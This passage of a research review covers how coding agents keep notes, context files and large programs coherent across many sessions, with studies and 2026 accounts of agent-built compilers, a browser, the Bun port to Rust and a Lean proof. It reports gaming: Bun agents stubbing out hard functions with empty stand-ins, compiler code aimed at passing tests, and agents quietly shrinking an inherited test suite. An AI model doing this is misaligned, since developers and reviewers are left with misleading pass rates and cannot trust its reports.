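The loss also slowed over time. In a longer test, GPT 5.4 scored 72.9 percent after 20 edits, equivalent to keeping an average of 98.4 percent per edit. At that rate, it would have scored 21 percent after 100 edits ($0.729^5 \approx 0.21$), but it scored 58.7 percent. One likely reason is that the most fragile content disappears first. The test also repeated the same edits, so content that survived them once may have been likely to survive them again.

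The facts in a project's notes probably disappear together too. If an agent drops a section on failed attempts because it looks unimportant, every attempt recorded there disappears. If the agent gets a component's name wrong, all the statements about that component become misleading.

For the strongest models, most of the damage was altered rather than missing content. A later agent may notice a gap in its notes, but it has no reason to question a changed number that still looks plausible. Checking whether a rewrite has suddenly shortened a file would catch some missing content but not these alterations.

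Python code was the main exception, with 17 of the 19 models tested keeping it nearly intact. So an agent could preserve a program through many sessions while damaging the documents that describe it.

These edits transformed whole documents, which is much more demanding than adding a line to a progress file. The documents were also only a few thousand tokens long, and scores were lower on larger ones. After 20 edits, GPT 5.4 scored 91.4 percent on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9 percent on those of about 10,000. Editing through tools with a basic harness, instead of writing out the whole document again, lowered the final scores of four models by 6 points on average. Models are improving quickly, though. GPT 4o, from 2024, scored 14.7 percent, and GPT 5.4 scored 71.5 percent. Laban and colleagues did not test the models of late 2026.

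*Agentic Context Engineering* (2025) describes an even more abrupt loss, which it calls context collapse. Agents built up a set of lessons while working with simulated apps, and a model rewrote the whole set after each step. As the text grew, the model tended to compress it into a much shorter, less informative summary, and the agents' performance dropped sharply. This case study shows how such a collapse can happen, but it doesn't measure how often collapses occur.

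Something similar happens to context files in real repositories. *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (Chakrabarti, 2026) compared files from 11 repositories before and after a sweeping rewrite. The average number of instructions fell from 111 to 27. Agents met 42.1 percent of the requirements in a set of test tasks with the old files and 37.5 percent with the rewritten ones.

### Why context files keep growing

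People make these sweeping rewrites because context files rarely shrink in any other way. Chakrabarti tracked 247,694 instructions in 1,867 repositories and found that the number in a file more than tripled over its lifetime. Two-thirds of the deleted instructions disappeared in rewrites that removed at least three-quarters of a file. After these rewrites, the files grew again, faster than before.

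Developers can easily add an instruction after an agent makes a mistake, but to delete it safely they need to know which mistake it prevents, and people soon forget. Removing the instruction as a test may not reveal this, because another instruction may prevent the same mistake. A developer could then safely delete either one but not both. To be certain which of a file's *n* instructions can be deleted together, they would have to test up to $2^n$ combinations.

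The timing of deletions supports this explanation. Developers mostly deleted recent instructions, and the chance of deletion halved about every three commits. If they were removing instructions that had gone out of date, older ones should disappear more often. A statistical model based on the idea that old instructions survive because they are the useful ones fitted the data much worse.

If the chance of deletion falls this quickly, some instructions stay forever and the file grows in proportion to the number of commits:

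$$\text{instructions} \approx \text{added per commit} \times \text{share never deleted} \times \text{commits}$$

Chakrabarti estimates that, without sweeping rewrites, 74.5 percent of instructions would never disappear. At that rate, a project that adds two instructions per commit would have about 149 after 100 commits.

Limiting the size of one file may only move the text elsewhere. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's AGENTS.md grew from 916 to 3,543 words in two weeks. A check that enforced a maximum length brought it down to 1,435 words by the end of the study, but the rules moved into skills and other files. Total rule text still tripled, from 4,921 to 15,122 words, despite one thorough manual cleanup.

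It is less certain that long files do harm. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026) found 42 bloated files, the longest of which had 1,477 lines. Part of that file described the product's features, which is of little use to an agent fixing a bug. But Gloaguen and colleagues found that length had no significant effect, and agents in Chakrabarti's comparison met more requirements with the long files than with the short rewritten ones. The effect of a rewrite may depend more on which content it removes than on how much.

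Agents can miss useful advice in large collections. In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026), Claude loaded every relevant skill in 49 percent of runs when only the relevant ones were available, and in 31 percent when irrelevant skills were available too.

### Correcting, deleting and checking

Correcting a stale line works better than deleting it. Mehtiyev and colleagues tested correcting, deleting and keeping the outdated test command. *The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (2026) made a similar comparison for coding conventions, using a written standard that matched the better practice in the code, one that required a worse practice, and no standard.

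| The line in the file | Agents chose the better convention | Runs that used the old test path | Sonnet's typical tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stale | 0% | 78 of 80 | 7.8 |
| Deleted | 33% | 1 of 80 | 7.8 |
| Correct | 100% | 0 of 80 | 5.8 |

Deleting the test command didn't save Sonnet any work, because it then had to find out how to run the tests. Deleting a bad convention helped, but the agents then followed their own habits, which were wrong two-thirds of the time.

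Agents can search for stale text themselves, but they miss a lot. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi had agents audit a copy of the repository that contained 47 known stale statements. One audit by Sonnet 5.5 found half of them on average, and three audits together found 64 percent. At least 93 percent of what each audit reported was correct. Nine audits by three models together found 30 of the 37 statements that another current file contradicted, but just 2 of the 5 that could be detected only from the project's history. The share that agents find in practice may be lower, because 22 of the 47 statements came from an earlier AI audit.

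Fixed checks are more dependable but narrower. One of the repository's recurring errors was an outdated count of its skills. Without a check, an agent that added a skill left at least one wrong count in each of three runs. With a check that compared the documents with the files before each commit, it corrected every count in both runs it completed. But the check couldn't detect any other kind of error, and whenever Hassanzadeh Aliabadi added a check for one kind of stale text, another kind turned up within nine days. A broader method is to warn the agent when code changes but its documentation doesn't, as the project in *Codified Context* does at the start of each session. The warning shows the agent where to look, but not whether the text is wrong.

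Xu and Wu added one sentence to the user's own instruction file. The sentence told agents to follow the existing code when it disagreed with the documentation and to report each conflict, so no one had to find the stale text first. The share of choices that followed the code rose from 4.2 to 91.4 percent, and both agents reported conflicts in all 160 runs. Codex stopped rewriting working code, and every test passed.

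But in their projects, the file was always the side that was out of date. When a team is removing MUI, its context file is right and its code is wrong, so the same sentence would tell agents to keep using MUI. Ghimire and Damian's results suggest that this is fairly common for rules about architecture. A team would need to mark which lines describe the code and which describe a change it wants.

### Appending, recording reasons and setting dates

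*Agentic Context Engineering* proposes avoiding context collapse by adding separate items and removing duplicates, so that no single step can wipe out the whole text. This makes the file longer. Chakrabarti compared a version of this method with three others over six rounds of updates, in which a model revised a set of instructions after seeing which requirements an agent had failed to meet. Excess size is how many more or fewer instructions a set has than a reference set.

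| Method | Excess size, coding | Requirements met, coding | Excess size, general requests | Requirements met, general requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free editing | +1.7% | 34.4% | +38.5% | 42.7% |
| Mostly appending | +29.9% | 28.3% | +95.7% | 40.9% |
| Revising the whole list each round | +101.0% | 33.2% | +305.7% | 48.8% |
| Free editing with recorded reasons | −32.7% | 35.7% | +14.5% | 47.8% |

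Revising the whole list made it grow rather than collapse, so collapse isn't inevitable, though six rounds may have been too few to cause it. The second and third methods were designed to store advice rather than binding instructions, and Chakrabarti had to adapt them, so the comparison may not be entirely fair to them.

In the last method, the model attached a comment to each instruction, recording the failure that had prompted it and whether the instruction had worked. The agent doing the tasks never saw these comments. In a simpler test with 51 rounds, files with comments ended 1.4 percent above the smallest adequate size, compared with 211.3 percent for files without them, and agents met the same share of requirements with either kind of file. In a shorter test, comments that the model wrote but could not read later gave less than half the benefit, so being able to read the reasons for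 instructions seems to help the model delete them safely.

The benefit in real repositories is less clear. When a model pruned context files using reasons reconstructed from the project's history, it cut them by 17 percent, and agents met 44.2 percent of requirements. Agents met 37.6 percent when the model pruned without reasons and 42.1 percent with the original files, so pruning with reasons gained only about two points over leaving the files alone.

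*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends giving every rule an owner, a reason, an event that triggers a review and a condition for deleting it. It also recommends small edits over large generated rewrites, because reviewers can see the changes more easily. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi suggests adding the model version that made the rule necessary and a date for testing it again. These proposals are sensible, but neither work measures whether such labels keep a file accurate.

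Retesting an old rule can be cheap, however. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi recreated five past failures with and without their fixes, in 30 runs costing about $3.55 in total. One fix was a rule to read the newest log entry first, because an agent had once quoted a decision that a later entry reversed. Sonnet 5.5 read the newest entry first in all three runs without the rule. Three runs can't prove that the rule is unnecessary, but they make it a good candidate for deletion.

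### Configuration files

Evidence on configuration, such as build settings and job schedules, is thin. Laban and colleagues tested some configuration formats, but Python was the only field in which most models were reliable. Treude and Baltes suggest that existing tools could detect outdated dependency versions, but they did not test this. When Hassanzadeh Aliabadi planted wrong job schedules in the documentation, agents found them in all 27 checks because another file contradicted them.

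Because software reads configuration directly, a setting that names a missing file will often cause an error the next time the program runs. A setting that works but has bad side effects is harder to notice. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi set up a timer to stop agents from editing outdated copies of files. But the timer also ran while agents were working, and some of its 197 automatic saves caused file conflicts. A later agent could have read the timer's schedule in the configuration, but would have needed a note explaining why the timer existed to know what might break if it turned the timer off.

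## What long unattended builds have shown

The longest sequences in the controlled experiments had about 20 steps. In 2026, several teams let agents build on one another's work for hundreds or thousands of sessions and published accounts of the results.

At Anthropic, agents built a C compiler, a program that translates C source code into instructions a processor can run (Nicholas Carlini, *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, 2026). At Cursor, which makes a coding tool, agents wrote a web browser (Wilson Lin, *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, 2026) and later wrote copies of the SQLite database (Lin, *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, 2026). Agents also translated Bun, a popular program for running JavaScript, from the language Zig into Rust (Jarred Sumner, *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, 2026). Huang, Liang and colleagues built another C compiler with a research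 system called EvoX Genesis (*Persistent recursive worlds enable autonomous software evolution*, 2026). The table also includes the OpenAI product that Lopopolo's team built without hand-written code.

| Program | Account | Size | Time | Agents | Cost of model use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler | Carlini | 100,000 lines | 2 weeks | 16 at once, nearly 2,000 sessions | Just under $20,000 |
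| Web browser | Lin | Over 1 million lines | About a week | About 2,000 at once | Not reported |
| OpenAI product | Lopopolo | About 1 million lines | 5 months | Not reported | Not reported |
| Bun in Rust | Sumner | About 780,000 lines | 11 days | About 64 at once | About $165,000 |
| Copies of SQLite | Lin | 4,645 and 9,908 lines in two runs | Over 4 hours each | Not reported | $1,339 to $10,565 each |
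| C compiler (Genesis) | Huang and colleagues | 219,676 lines | 5 days | 1,019 sessions | $44 |

Carlini's compiler can build the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, while Huang and colleagues report using theirs to build smaller programs such as SQLite. Huang and colleagues also used a different model, DeepSeek V4 Flash.

### A compiler built in a loop

Carlini's harness was a short script that started a new session of Claude Opus 4.6 whenever the last one ended. Each agent worked in a fresh copy of the project. It claimed a task by saving a text file in a shared folder, and removed the file after merging its work. No agent managed the others, so each one usually picked the most obvious next problem. It learned the state of the project from the tests, READMEs and progress files, and sometimes from a running list of failed approaches to a difficult bug.

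The finished compiler could build Linux for three kinds of processor and passed about 99 percent of most compiler test suites. But near the end of the project, agents frequently broke existing features when they added new ones. Carlini added automatic checks to stop them from committing such changes. He doesn't report how much the checks reduced the problem, but when he describes the compiler's remaining limitations, he again writes that new features and fixes frequently broke existing behaviour. He also writes that the project had nearly reached the limits of Opus's abilities.

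Regressions also built up in the sequences that Deng and colleagues studied. But the work left at the end of Carlini's project was the hardest, so the regressions there don't prove that the code had become harder to change.

In *The Claude C Compiler* (2026), Chris Lattner, who built the widely used C compiler Clang, reviewed the published code and its history. He found that the first major commit set out the basic architecture almost in one go. The major parts had very good design documents, and the design followed what universities teach and existing compilers do. He also found choices that seemed aimed at passing the tests rather than handling C in general. He expected the compiler to do poorly on programs unlike those in its tests, and the project's bug reports seemed to confirm this.

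The agents kept a recognisable structure through nearly 2,000 sessions, but their training data included many descriptions of that structure, so a program without a standard design would be a harder test.

### A browser with errors in nearly every version

Lin's first groups of agents coordinated through a shared file, but they forgot to release tasks they had claimed and avoided difficult work. *Towards self-driving codebases* (Lin, 2026) describes the design that replaced this one. Planner agents divided up the goal and wrote no code. Each worker agent completed one task in its own copy of the project, then sent the planner a handoff note that included concerns, findings and departures from the plan. Lin also had agents keep their working notes current by rewriting them frequently instead of adding to the end.

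The repository included the official web standards, and agents cited them in code comments, so a later agent could look up what a piece of code was supposed to do. Lin said in an interview (Willison, 2026, *Wilson Lin on FastRender*) that the agents also made some large decisions themselves. One switched off JavaScript because the browser's own engine for it wasn't finished. Another added an existing JavaScript engine as a stopgap while other agents worked on the new one.

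An early version, designed to show pages without JavaScript, ended up with an architecture that could not be extended into a full browser. Lin blames his initial instructions. In a later run, agents split the program into many packages. This badly broke the program, but they had it working again within a few days. The early version supports the argument of Orlanski and colleagues that early designs limit later work, though the later run shows that agents can sometimes replace such a design.

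Outsiders had trouble compiling the published code. A programmer writing as embedding-shapes (2026) got 34 errors when he tried, and he looked back through 100 commits without finding one that compiled cleanly (*Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence*). Willison reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (a different post from Lin's of the same title) that he got a working browser window once Cursor had added build instructions.

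The errors resulted partly from Lin's method. When he required every commit to be perfect, one small mistake could stop the whole system, and many agents would rush to fix it at once. He therefore tolerated a small, steady number of errors, because other agents usually fixed them after a few commits. But someone who takes over such a project needs a version that works. Lin suggests keeping a separate branch for this, where an agent regularly copies the project and repairs the copy.

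Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor’s AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) gives the code 1.3 out of 5 for maintainability, which puts it among the worst 5 percent of systems the company sees. The code scored 2.1 for architecture. The company estimates that a typical change would take about four times as long as in a program that scored 4. It sells the software that produced these scores, and it did not test the estimate by having a person or an agent change the code. Lin says new agents could still understand the code and make progress, but he gives no measurements.

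### Translating Bun

Sumner, a co-founder of Bun, works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. He used an early version of Claude Fable 5 for much of the translation. He spent about three hours discussing how to translate Zig patterns into Rust, and Claude wrote the conclusions in a porting guide. Agents then produced a second file that recorded how long each piece of data had to stay in memory. All later agents worked from these two files, so they didn't have to settle the same questions again.

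For each file, one agent wrote the new code, two others looked for reasons it was wrong, and a fourth made corrections. When Sumner asked agents to make everything compile, they began replacing difficult functions with empty stand-ins and writing long comments to justify workarounds. He told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

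After 6,778 commits, the new version of Bun passed all the existing tests, which make more than a million checks. Users and developers still found 19 regressions, all since fixed. In one case, an agent had set the size of a memory block to 64 where the original used 2,048. It left a comment saying the number was a placeholder until a later phase, but no later agent replaced it before the merge. Bun could then store about 270,000 long file names instead of 8.4 million, and some real projects reached the new limit.

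The agent had left an accurate note in the right place, but its successors didn't act on it. Anthropic's guide to such migrations has agents mark doubtful code with a standard label so that it is easy to find. The guide also recommends correcting the written rules and regenerating the affected files instead of patching them by hand. Mike Krieger of Anthropic went further when he moved a Python program to TypeScript. He ran the whole translation, improved the rules, threw the code away and started again, keeping only the third version. Throwing code away worked here because he could compare each new version with the original program.

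The Bun translation ships in Claude Code, so it works in daily use. But the agents followed an architecture that people had designed over several years, and they finished in 11 days. The project therefore shows little about how well agents maintain their own designs.

### Changing the model halfway through

Huang and colleagues tested whether a different model could continue a large project. GLM 5.2 had built a compiler in 504 sessions. Two groups of new agents continued from the same 105,420-line repository, one using GLM and the other DeepSeek V4 Flash. They had the code, the tests and a context file in each directory, but none of the earlier conversations. Both groups extended the compiler. KC and Budathoki had seen handoffs between models work on single bug fixes, and the handoff to DeepSeek worked on a far larger program.

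The compiler in the table, which DeepSeek built from scratch, provides some evidence that repairs last. At first it handled 61 of 100 randomly generated C programs correctly. After repairs it handled 93, and the other seven timed out, as they did with an established compiler. All 93 still passed after a later revision.

Huang and colleagues also report that 929 of 1,015 sessions contributed commits that remained in the project's history. That figure is weaker evidence about the code, because a commit stays in the history even if later agents rewrite everything in it.

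### Tests as the memory of required behaviour

In all these builds, new agents relied on tests to learn what the program must do and whether it still did it. Carlini put most of his effort into the tests and the rest of the agents' environment. His test software printed only a few lines, to avoid filling the context window, and saved the details in a log. It wrote the word "ERROR" and the reason on the same line, so an agent could find both with one search. Agents could also run a sample of 1 or 10 percent of the tests. Each agent's sample stayed the same, so it could notice its own regressions quickly, but the samples differed between agents, so the group still covered everything.

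A single large test can leave agents stuck. When Carlini's agents tried to compile Linux, they all hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's work. He therefore used GCC, an established compiler, for most of the kernel's files and the new compiler for a random selection. If the kernel failed, the new compiler had mishandled something in that selection, so different agents could look for different bugs.

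Tests can also be wrong or too weak. Anthropic recommends running them on the original program, which should pass, and then on a deliberately broken copy, which should fail.

Even good tests preserve only the behaviour they check. Huang and colleagues' agents built software for WebGL, a standard for drawing graphics in web browsers. The software passed 2,017 of 2,019 pages of the standard's tests, but when it drew 38 selected pages made with a popular graphics library, only 16 looked close enough to the reference images.

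Agents can also change the tests they inherit. In the compiler that DeepSeek took over from GLM, one set of tests shrank from 1,870 to 1,820, and the final version passed all 1,820. The project recorded reasons for the exclusions, such as unsupported features and faulty reference outputs. The branch that stayed with GLM passed 1,445 of the 1,448 tests it had kept. A successor who saw only the two pass rates could easily think they came from the same tests.

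### A short index to maintained documents

Lopopolo's team first put all its guidance in one large AGENTS.md. The file took up space that the agent needed for the task and quickly filled with outdated rules. Agents couldn't tell which ones still applied, and the team had no good way to check the rules automatically.

The team cut AGENTS.md to about 100 lines and used it as a map to a folder of documents, which became the official record of the project. An agent starts with the map, then opens the document it needs:

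- **Design documents** explain decisions and state whether someone has verified them.
- **Plans** record the progress of larger tasks and the decisions made along the way. The team keeps finished plans as well as active ones.
- **A debt list** names known problems that remain.
- **A quality document** grades each part of the product and tracks its weaknesses over time.

These documents are meant to record the reasons for the code and the work still to do. Automatic checks look for broken links, missing structure and outdated material. A "doc-gardening" agent also compares the documents with the code and proposes corrections. Lopopolo doesn't report how many errors the agent finds. Regular audits probably still miss some errors, as they did in Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's repository.

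Lin's newer harness ties documents more closely to the code. Code that depends on a design decision contains a reference to the document that records it, and the compiler checks the reference. If two planners have made conflicting decisions, another agent merges their documents, and the references lead to the code that has to change. The agents also maintain a shared guide whose index every new agent receives. In it they mainly record what surprised them, within a line limit.

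### Automatic checks on architecture

A written rule works only if agents read and follow it, and Ghimire and Damian found that some code breaks such rules from the start. Lopopolo's team instead had Codex write programs that reject rule-breaking changes.

Each area of the OpenAI product has the same six layers, from basic data types to the user interface, and code may depend on other layers in only one direction. Services that many areas share, such as login, must come in through a single interface. The layers are meant to show where code belongs and which other parts a change could affect. When an agent breaks a rule, the error message includes instructions for fixing the problem, so the agent gets them even if it never opened the design document.

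The team's checks also limit file size. Lin's agents had the same problem Thoughtworks described, with many of them each adding a little to the same file until it became huge. In his newer harness, a worker can flag such a file, and the system then blocks new commits to it while another agent splits it up.

Strict rules can make agents too cautious. Lin found that agents avoided changing central code even when it needed to change. He now lets an agent break other parts of the program on purpose if it leaves a comment explaining why. The compiler then reports an error wherever the old design is still in use, and an agent that sees the error can read the comment and update its own code.

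### Clean-up on a schedule

Lopopolo's team replaced its Friday clean-ups with background tasks for Codex:

1. The team writes down a specific principle, such as using a shared helper function instead of writing a new one.
2. Agents regularly search the repository for code that departs from the principle.
3. They update the quality grades and propose small repairs.
4. A person or an agent reviews each repair, usually in under a minute, and the system merges it automatically.

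This is meant to keep the code consistent and stop agents from copying a poor pattern for weeks. Carlini gave similar jobs to particular agents. One merged duplicate code, another criticised the design and restructured it, and a third maintained the documentation.

During the translation of Bun, agents repaired "unsafe" code, where Rust's memory checks don't fully apply, on a separate branch. *Anthropic RUSTed the BUN* reports that they merged these repairs into the translation branch 27 times. About 4 percent of the code was still unsafe in July. Sumner expects the share to fall, but some unsafe code will remain because Bun uses libraries written in C and C++.

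### Did the upkeep hold off decay?

The closest thing to a control group comes from Cursor, where Lin gave an old and a new version of the harness the same task, models and time limit. The agents had to build SQLite in Rust from its 835-page manual, without seeing the original code or the tests. After four hours, runs with the new version passed 73 to 85 percent of the tests, while runs with the old one passed 11 to 77 percent. The first three rows below come from runs with the model Grok 4.5. Lin stopped the old version's Grok 4.5 run before its second hour.

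| | Old harness | New harness |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts between agents' changes | More than 70,000 | Fewer than 1,000 |
| Conflicts in the worst file | 7,771 | 47 |
| Separate packages in the program | 54 | 9 |
| Lines of code, with Fable 5 planning | 64,305 | 9,908 |
| Lines of code, with Opus 4.8 planning | 19,013 | 4,645 |

With Fable 5 planning, both versions eventually passed every test, but the old harness produced more than six times as much code. The same models can therefore leave very different programs behind depending on the harness. But Lin changed the planning, reviews, documents and handling of large files at once, so the comparison doesn't show which change helped. The shorter program would probably be easier to extend, but Lin didn't test this by asking new agents to add the same feature to both finished programs.

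The other builds were not compared with any alternative. Builders also choose which projects to publish, so public successes are a bad guide to how often long builds succeed. In *We should be more ambitious with the software we build*, Dan Luu praises pgrust, an AI-assisted rewrite of the Postgres database whose testing was thorough enough to find bugs in Postgres itself. But he says almost all such rewrites are poor, and that he would have dismissed this one if he hadn't known its creator. Most accounts of long builds also come from companies that sell the models or tools involved.

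People guided these builds more than the word "unattended" suggests. Lin's browser runs continued without intervention, but he revised the instructions between runs. Sumner spent most of the 11 days watching his agents' output and changing their instructions. Lopopolo's engineers chose the work and checked the results. The skill of the people involved may account for much of the success, so a team that copied only the file layout might do much worse.

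Carlini used the same compiler project to test successive Claude models. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real project, and Opus 4.6 produced one that could build Linux. A newer model might get past the point where Carlini's agents kept breaking things, or it might just reach that point later, in a larger program.

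Agents can clearly extend a large, working program through thousands of sessions without remembering the earlier ones. None of the builders reports whether structural erosion increased over time, or whether the same kind of change took more work at the end than at the beginning. The closest figure comes from Lopopolo, whose engineers each merged an average of 3.5 sets of changes per day, a rate that rose as the team grew from three to seven. Erosion hadn't visibly slowed them down, but the changes may have become smaller on average, and better models or tools could have hidden a slowdown.

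Huang and colleagues plan to keep a program's code fixed while varying the documents and other records that agents inherit with it, which would show how much those records contribute. The effects of time are harder to test. Lopopolo's product had the longest history of these builds, at five months, and he writes that his team doesn't yet know how well its architecture will stay coherent over years.

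## Can people still read and take over what agents build?

A direct test would ask engineers to change a program that agents had built, and compare them with engineers who took over a similar program built by people. The closest large experiment, *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025), used code written by people with AI help. It ran in late 2024, before coding agents were common.

### Extending code that someone wrote with AI help

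The experiment had 151 participants, 95 percent of them professional developers, who worked on a small Java web application for finding recipes. In the first phase, developers changed the search to take time into account. They produced 39 solutions with AI assistants, mostly GitHub Copilot and ChatGPT, and 37 without. In the second phase, 75 new developers each received one of these solutions at random and, without using AI, changed the search to take cost into account too.

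| Second-phase result | Code written with AI help | Code written without |
|---|---|---|
| Median time | 136 minutes | 173 minutes |
| Average CodeHealth (out of 10) | 8.49 | 8.44 |
| Median test coverage | 70% | 70% |
| Average self-rated productivity (from 1 to 5) | 3.95 | 4.06 |

All four differences could be due to chance. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference in time runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower with the AI-assisted code. Borg and colleagues wanted at least 128 people in the second phase but had 75, which gave them a 57 percent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect and a 17 percent chance of detecting a small one. The experiment is therefore good evidence against a large penalty, but not against a modest one.

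The time measurements were also rough. Nearly half of all participants took breaks, so the researchers replaced many of the recorded times with the participants' own estimates. Only a third of the developers assigned to the second phase submitted a working solution, and the results leave out everyone who gave up.

The two kinds of code did lead to different problems. Developers who inherited AI-assisted code made an already complex function worse in 55 percent of cases, compared with 31 percent for those who inherited unassisted code. The AI-assisted solutions tended to handle several cases inside one function, and the next developer often added another. Developers who inherited unassisted code more often ended up with functions that passed around many loose values (26 percent, compared with 8 percent), because the original developers had split the work into smaller functions. The AI-assisted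 code wasn't worse in every respect, and developers who inherited it also removed complex functions more often.

The result is weak evidence about programs that agents build on their own. In the first phase, a person chose the design, directed the assistant and submitted the work. The original application had about 2,500 lines, which a newcomer can read in a day, and each program was handed over only once. Borg and colleagues call for similar experiments with agents.

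The closest evidence on programs from long unattended builds is Software Improvement Group's untested estimate that Cursor's browser would be slow to change. An engineer who takes over such a program today would probably have an agent to explain it, which the developers in the second phase did not have.

### Clean code that nobody knows

A team can lose its understanding of a program it already owns. Storey (2026), a professor of computer science at the University of Victoria, calls this cognitive debt. Unlike technical debt, it is in the developers' heads rather than in the code. In a passage that Willison quotes, she argues that even if agents write code that is easy to understand, the people involved may have "simply lost the plot" and not know what the program is supposed to do, how it carries out their intentions, or how to change it. Osmani calls a similar problem comprehension debt.

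Like Naur, Storey describes a team losing its shared theory of the program. But Naur's programmers built their theory by writing the code, and could lose it only when the team broke up. If agents write the code, the team may never form a theory. According to Storey, this cognitive debt tends not to show up as failing builds or bugs, so a team might notice it only when it has to make a decision that it can't leave to an agent.

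This makes the claim hard to test. Storey's post draws on a student team she coached, and her later article, *Cognitive debt*, reports that practitioners told her cognitive debt was a significant challenge for them. Those accounts make the problem credible but can't show how common it is. LeadDev's *AI coding creates two kinds of debt. You’re only measuring one* (2026) describes it as debt that nobody is measuring. It contrasts two interns who used AI equally often, and attributes the difference between them to whether they engaged with what the AI produced. It also warns that engineers' own satisfaction is a poor guide to whether their skills are growing.

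*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Martin-Lopez and colleagues as evidence that AI-generated code weakens developers' understanding of the code and their sense of owning it. The paper's own study measured how much of the new code anyone other than its author had looked at, which is a less direct measure of whether people can still take the code over.

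### Twice as many changes, and less human review

He et al. studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. They followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, when the company labelled about 90 percent of pull requests as AI-authored. The researchers attribute at least a 1.5-fold increase to developers' own use of AI, but can't tell how much of the rest came from AI.

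Quality did not visibly decline. The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-authored change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature.

Reviewers could not keep up, however. The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times and the number of reviewers only 1.5 times.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
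|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

These shares understate the change, because the total was growing. If the starting figures hold for early 2025, the number of pull requests that no second person reviewed grew about ninefold:

$$\frac{0.32 \times 3.1}{0.11} \approx 9$$

The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while approvals without comments roughly doubled. Such an approval may follow a careful reading or a glance, and the data don't show which.

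A low revert rate doesn't show that people understand the code. People revert a change when they notice a problem, trace it to the change and can still undo the change. They have no reason to revert code that works, even if nobody could explain it. Less scrutiny could lower the rate, since people find fewer problems in code they don't read. A team may also repair a bad change instead of undoing it, especially if later work depends on it. He and colleagues say that reverts and quick fixes don't capture defects, incidents or maintainability, and they conclude only that quality did not suddenly drop.

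One result may indicate that AI-authored changes are harder for people to handle. They took about 20 percent longer to go from first human review to merging than other changes of the same size by the same author in the same month. They also received about 9 percent more human comments, but did not need more rounds of revision. He et al. think reviewers were paying closer attention, but reviewers might also have needed more time to understand the changes.

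This company gave its developers unlimited AI tools and pressed them to produce more, so its experience may be extreme. Two studies of public repositories suggest that review has declined unevenly. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers AI-related repositories from 224 organisations. People other than the author reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests with no sign of AI, and the typical rate for those with such signs was 8.1 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the analysis gave contributors more equal weight, so a few very active people probably caused it. Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50 percent in early 2024, before they had agents, to below 30 percent. Their rate was already low, so part of the difference between them and other contributors comes from how they worked before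 they had agents.

The other study, *On Autopilot?* (2026), found that most pull requests made with AI were closed without an explicit review. About two-thirds came from people with no ownership of the code they were changing. AI-assisted changes by people with little ownership went through faster and with less scrutiny than those by core members, the opposite of the pattern for pull requests made without AI. The newcomers' changes may have been simpler, but they mostly went without review, which is one of the main ways that newcomers learn how a program works.

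Monperrus would replace this kind of review with agents, and the company came close to doing so. Its revert rate is consistent with his view that agents can guard against obvious faults, but the rate doesn't show whether the company's engineers could still take over.

### A correct proof that nobody could read

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He released the proof without a paper, as about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. In November 2026, mathematicians had to decide what to do with a result that was certainly correct but almost impossible to read.

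The next day, volunteers certified the proof without having to follow its argument. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out four checks:

1. Experts confirmed that the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library, says what mathematicians mean by it.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
3. Two separate tools confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement.
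4. Several independent proof checkers accepted the proof.

People had to understand only the short statement being proved, and computers handled the rest. The proof is therefore a limited guide to ordinary software, where nobody has a complete statement of what the program should do. The Rust version of Bun, for example, passed all its tests and still had regressions. An engineer who can't read such a program also has no proof that it is correct.

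The proof was extremely hard to read. Jay (2026) reports in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, that only one of its roughly 175,000 files contained any comments. Alpöge first said that a written version would run to more than 250,000 pages. He later called that figure a joke, according to Landymore (2026) in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, who puts the real length at 60,000 pages. Alpöge added that he couldn't produce anything readable anyway, and that he expected most of the material to turn out to be unnecessary.

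### How the proof became 230 times shorter

Volunteers first tried to shorten the proof by deleting unnecessary parts, and one project looked for code that the final theorem never used. Jay reports that removing such code could shorten the proof by at most about 8 percent, and that the trimmed version never compiled. Dehaye (2026) reports in *News from the front lines of AI disruption* that a larger community effort had shortened the proof by about a fifth by November 26.

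The big reduction came from rewriting. On November 25, Luke Sernau, a researcher at Anthropic, posted a new version that he had made with colleagues and Claude. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, confirmed that its theorems are identical to the original ones and that it passes the same kinds of checks. It comes in two editions:

| Version | Lines of code | Lines including comments and blank lines | Files |
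|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | About 17.5 million | About 175,000 |
| Readable edition | About 300,000 | About 478,000 | 801 |
| Compact edition | About 76,000 | About 113,000 | 792 |

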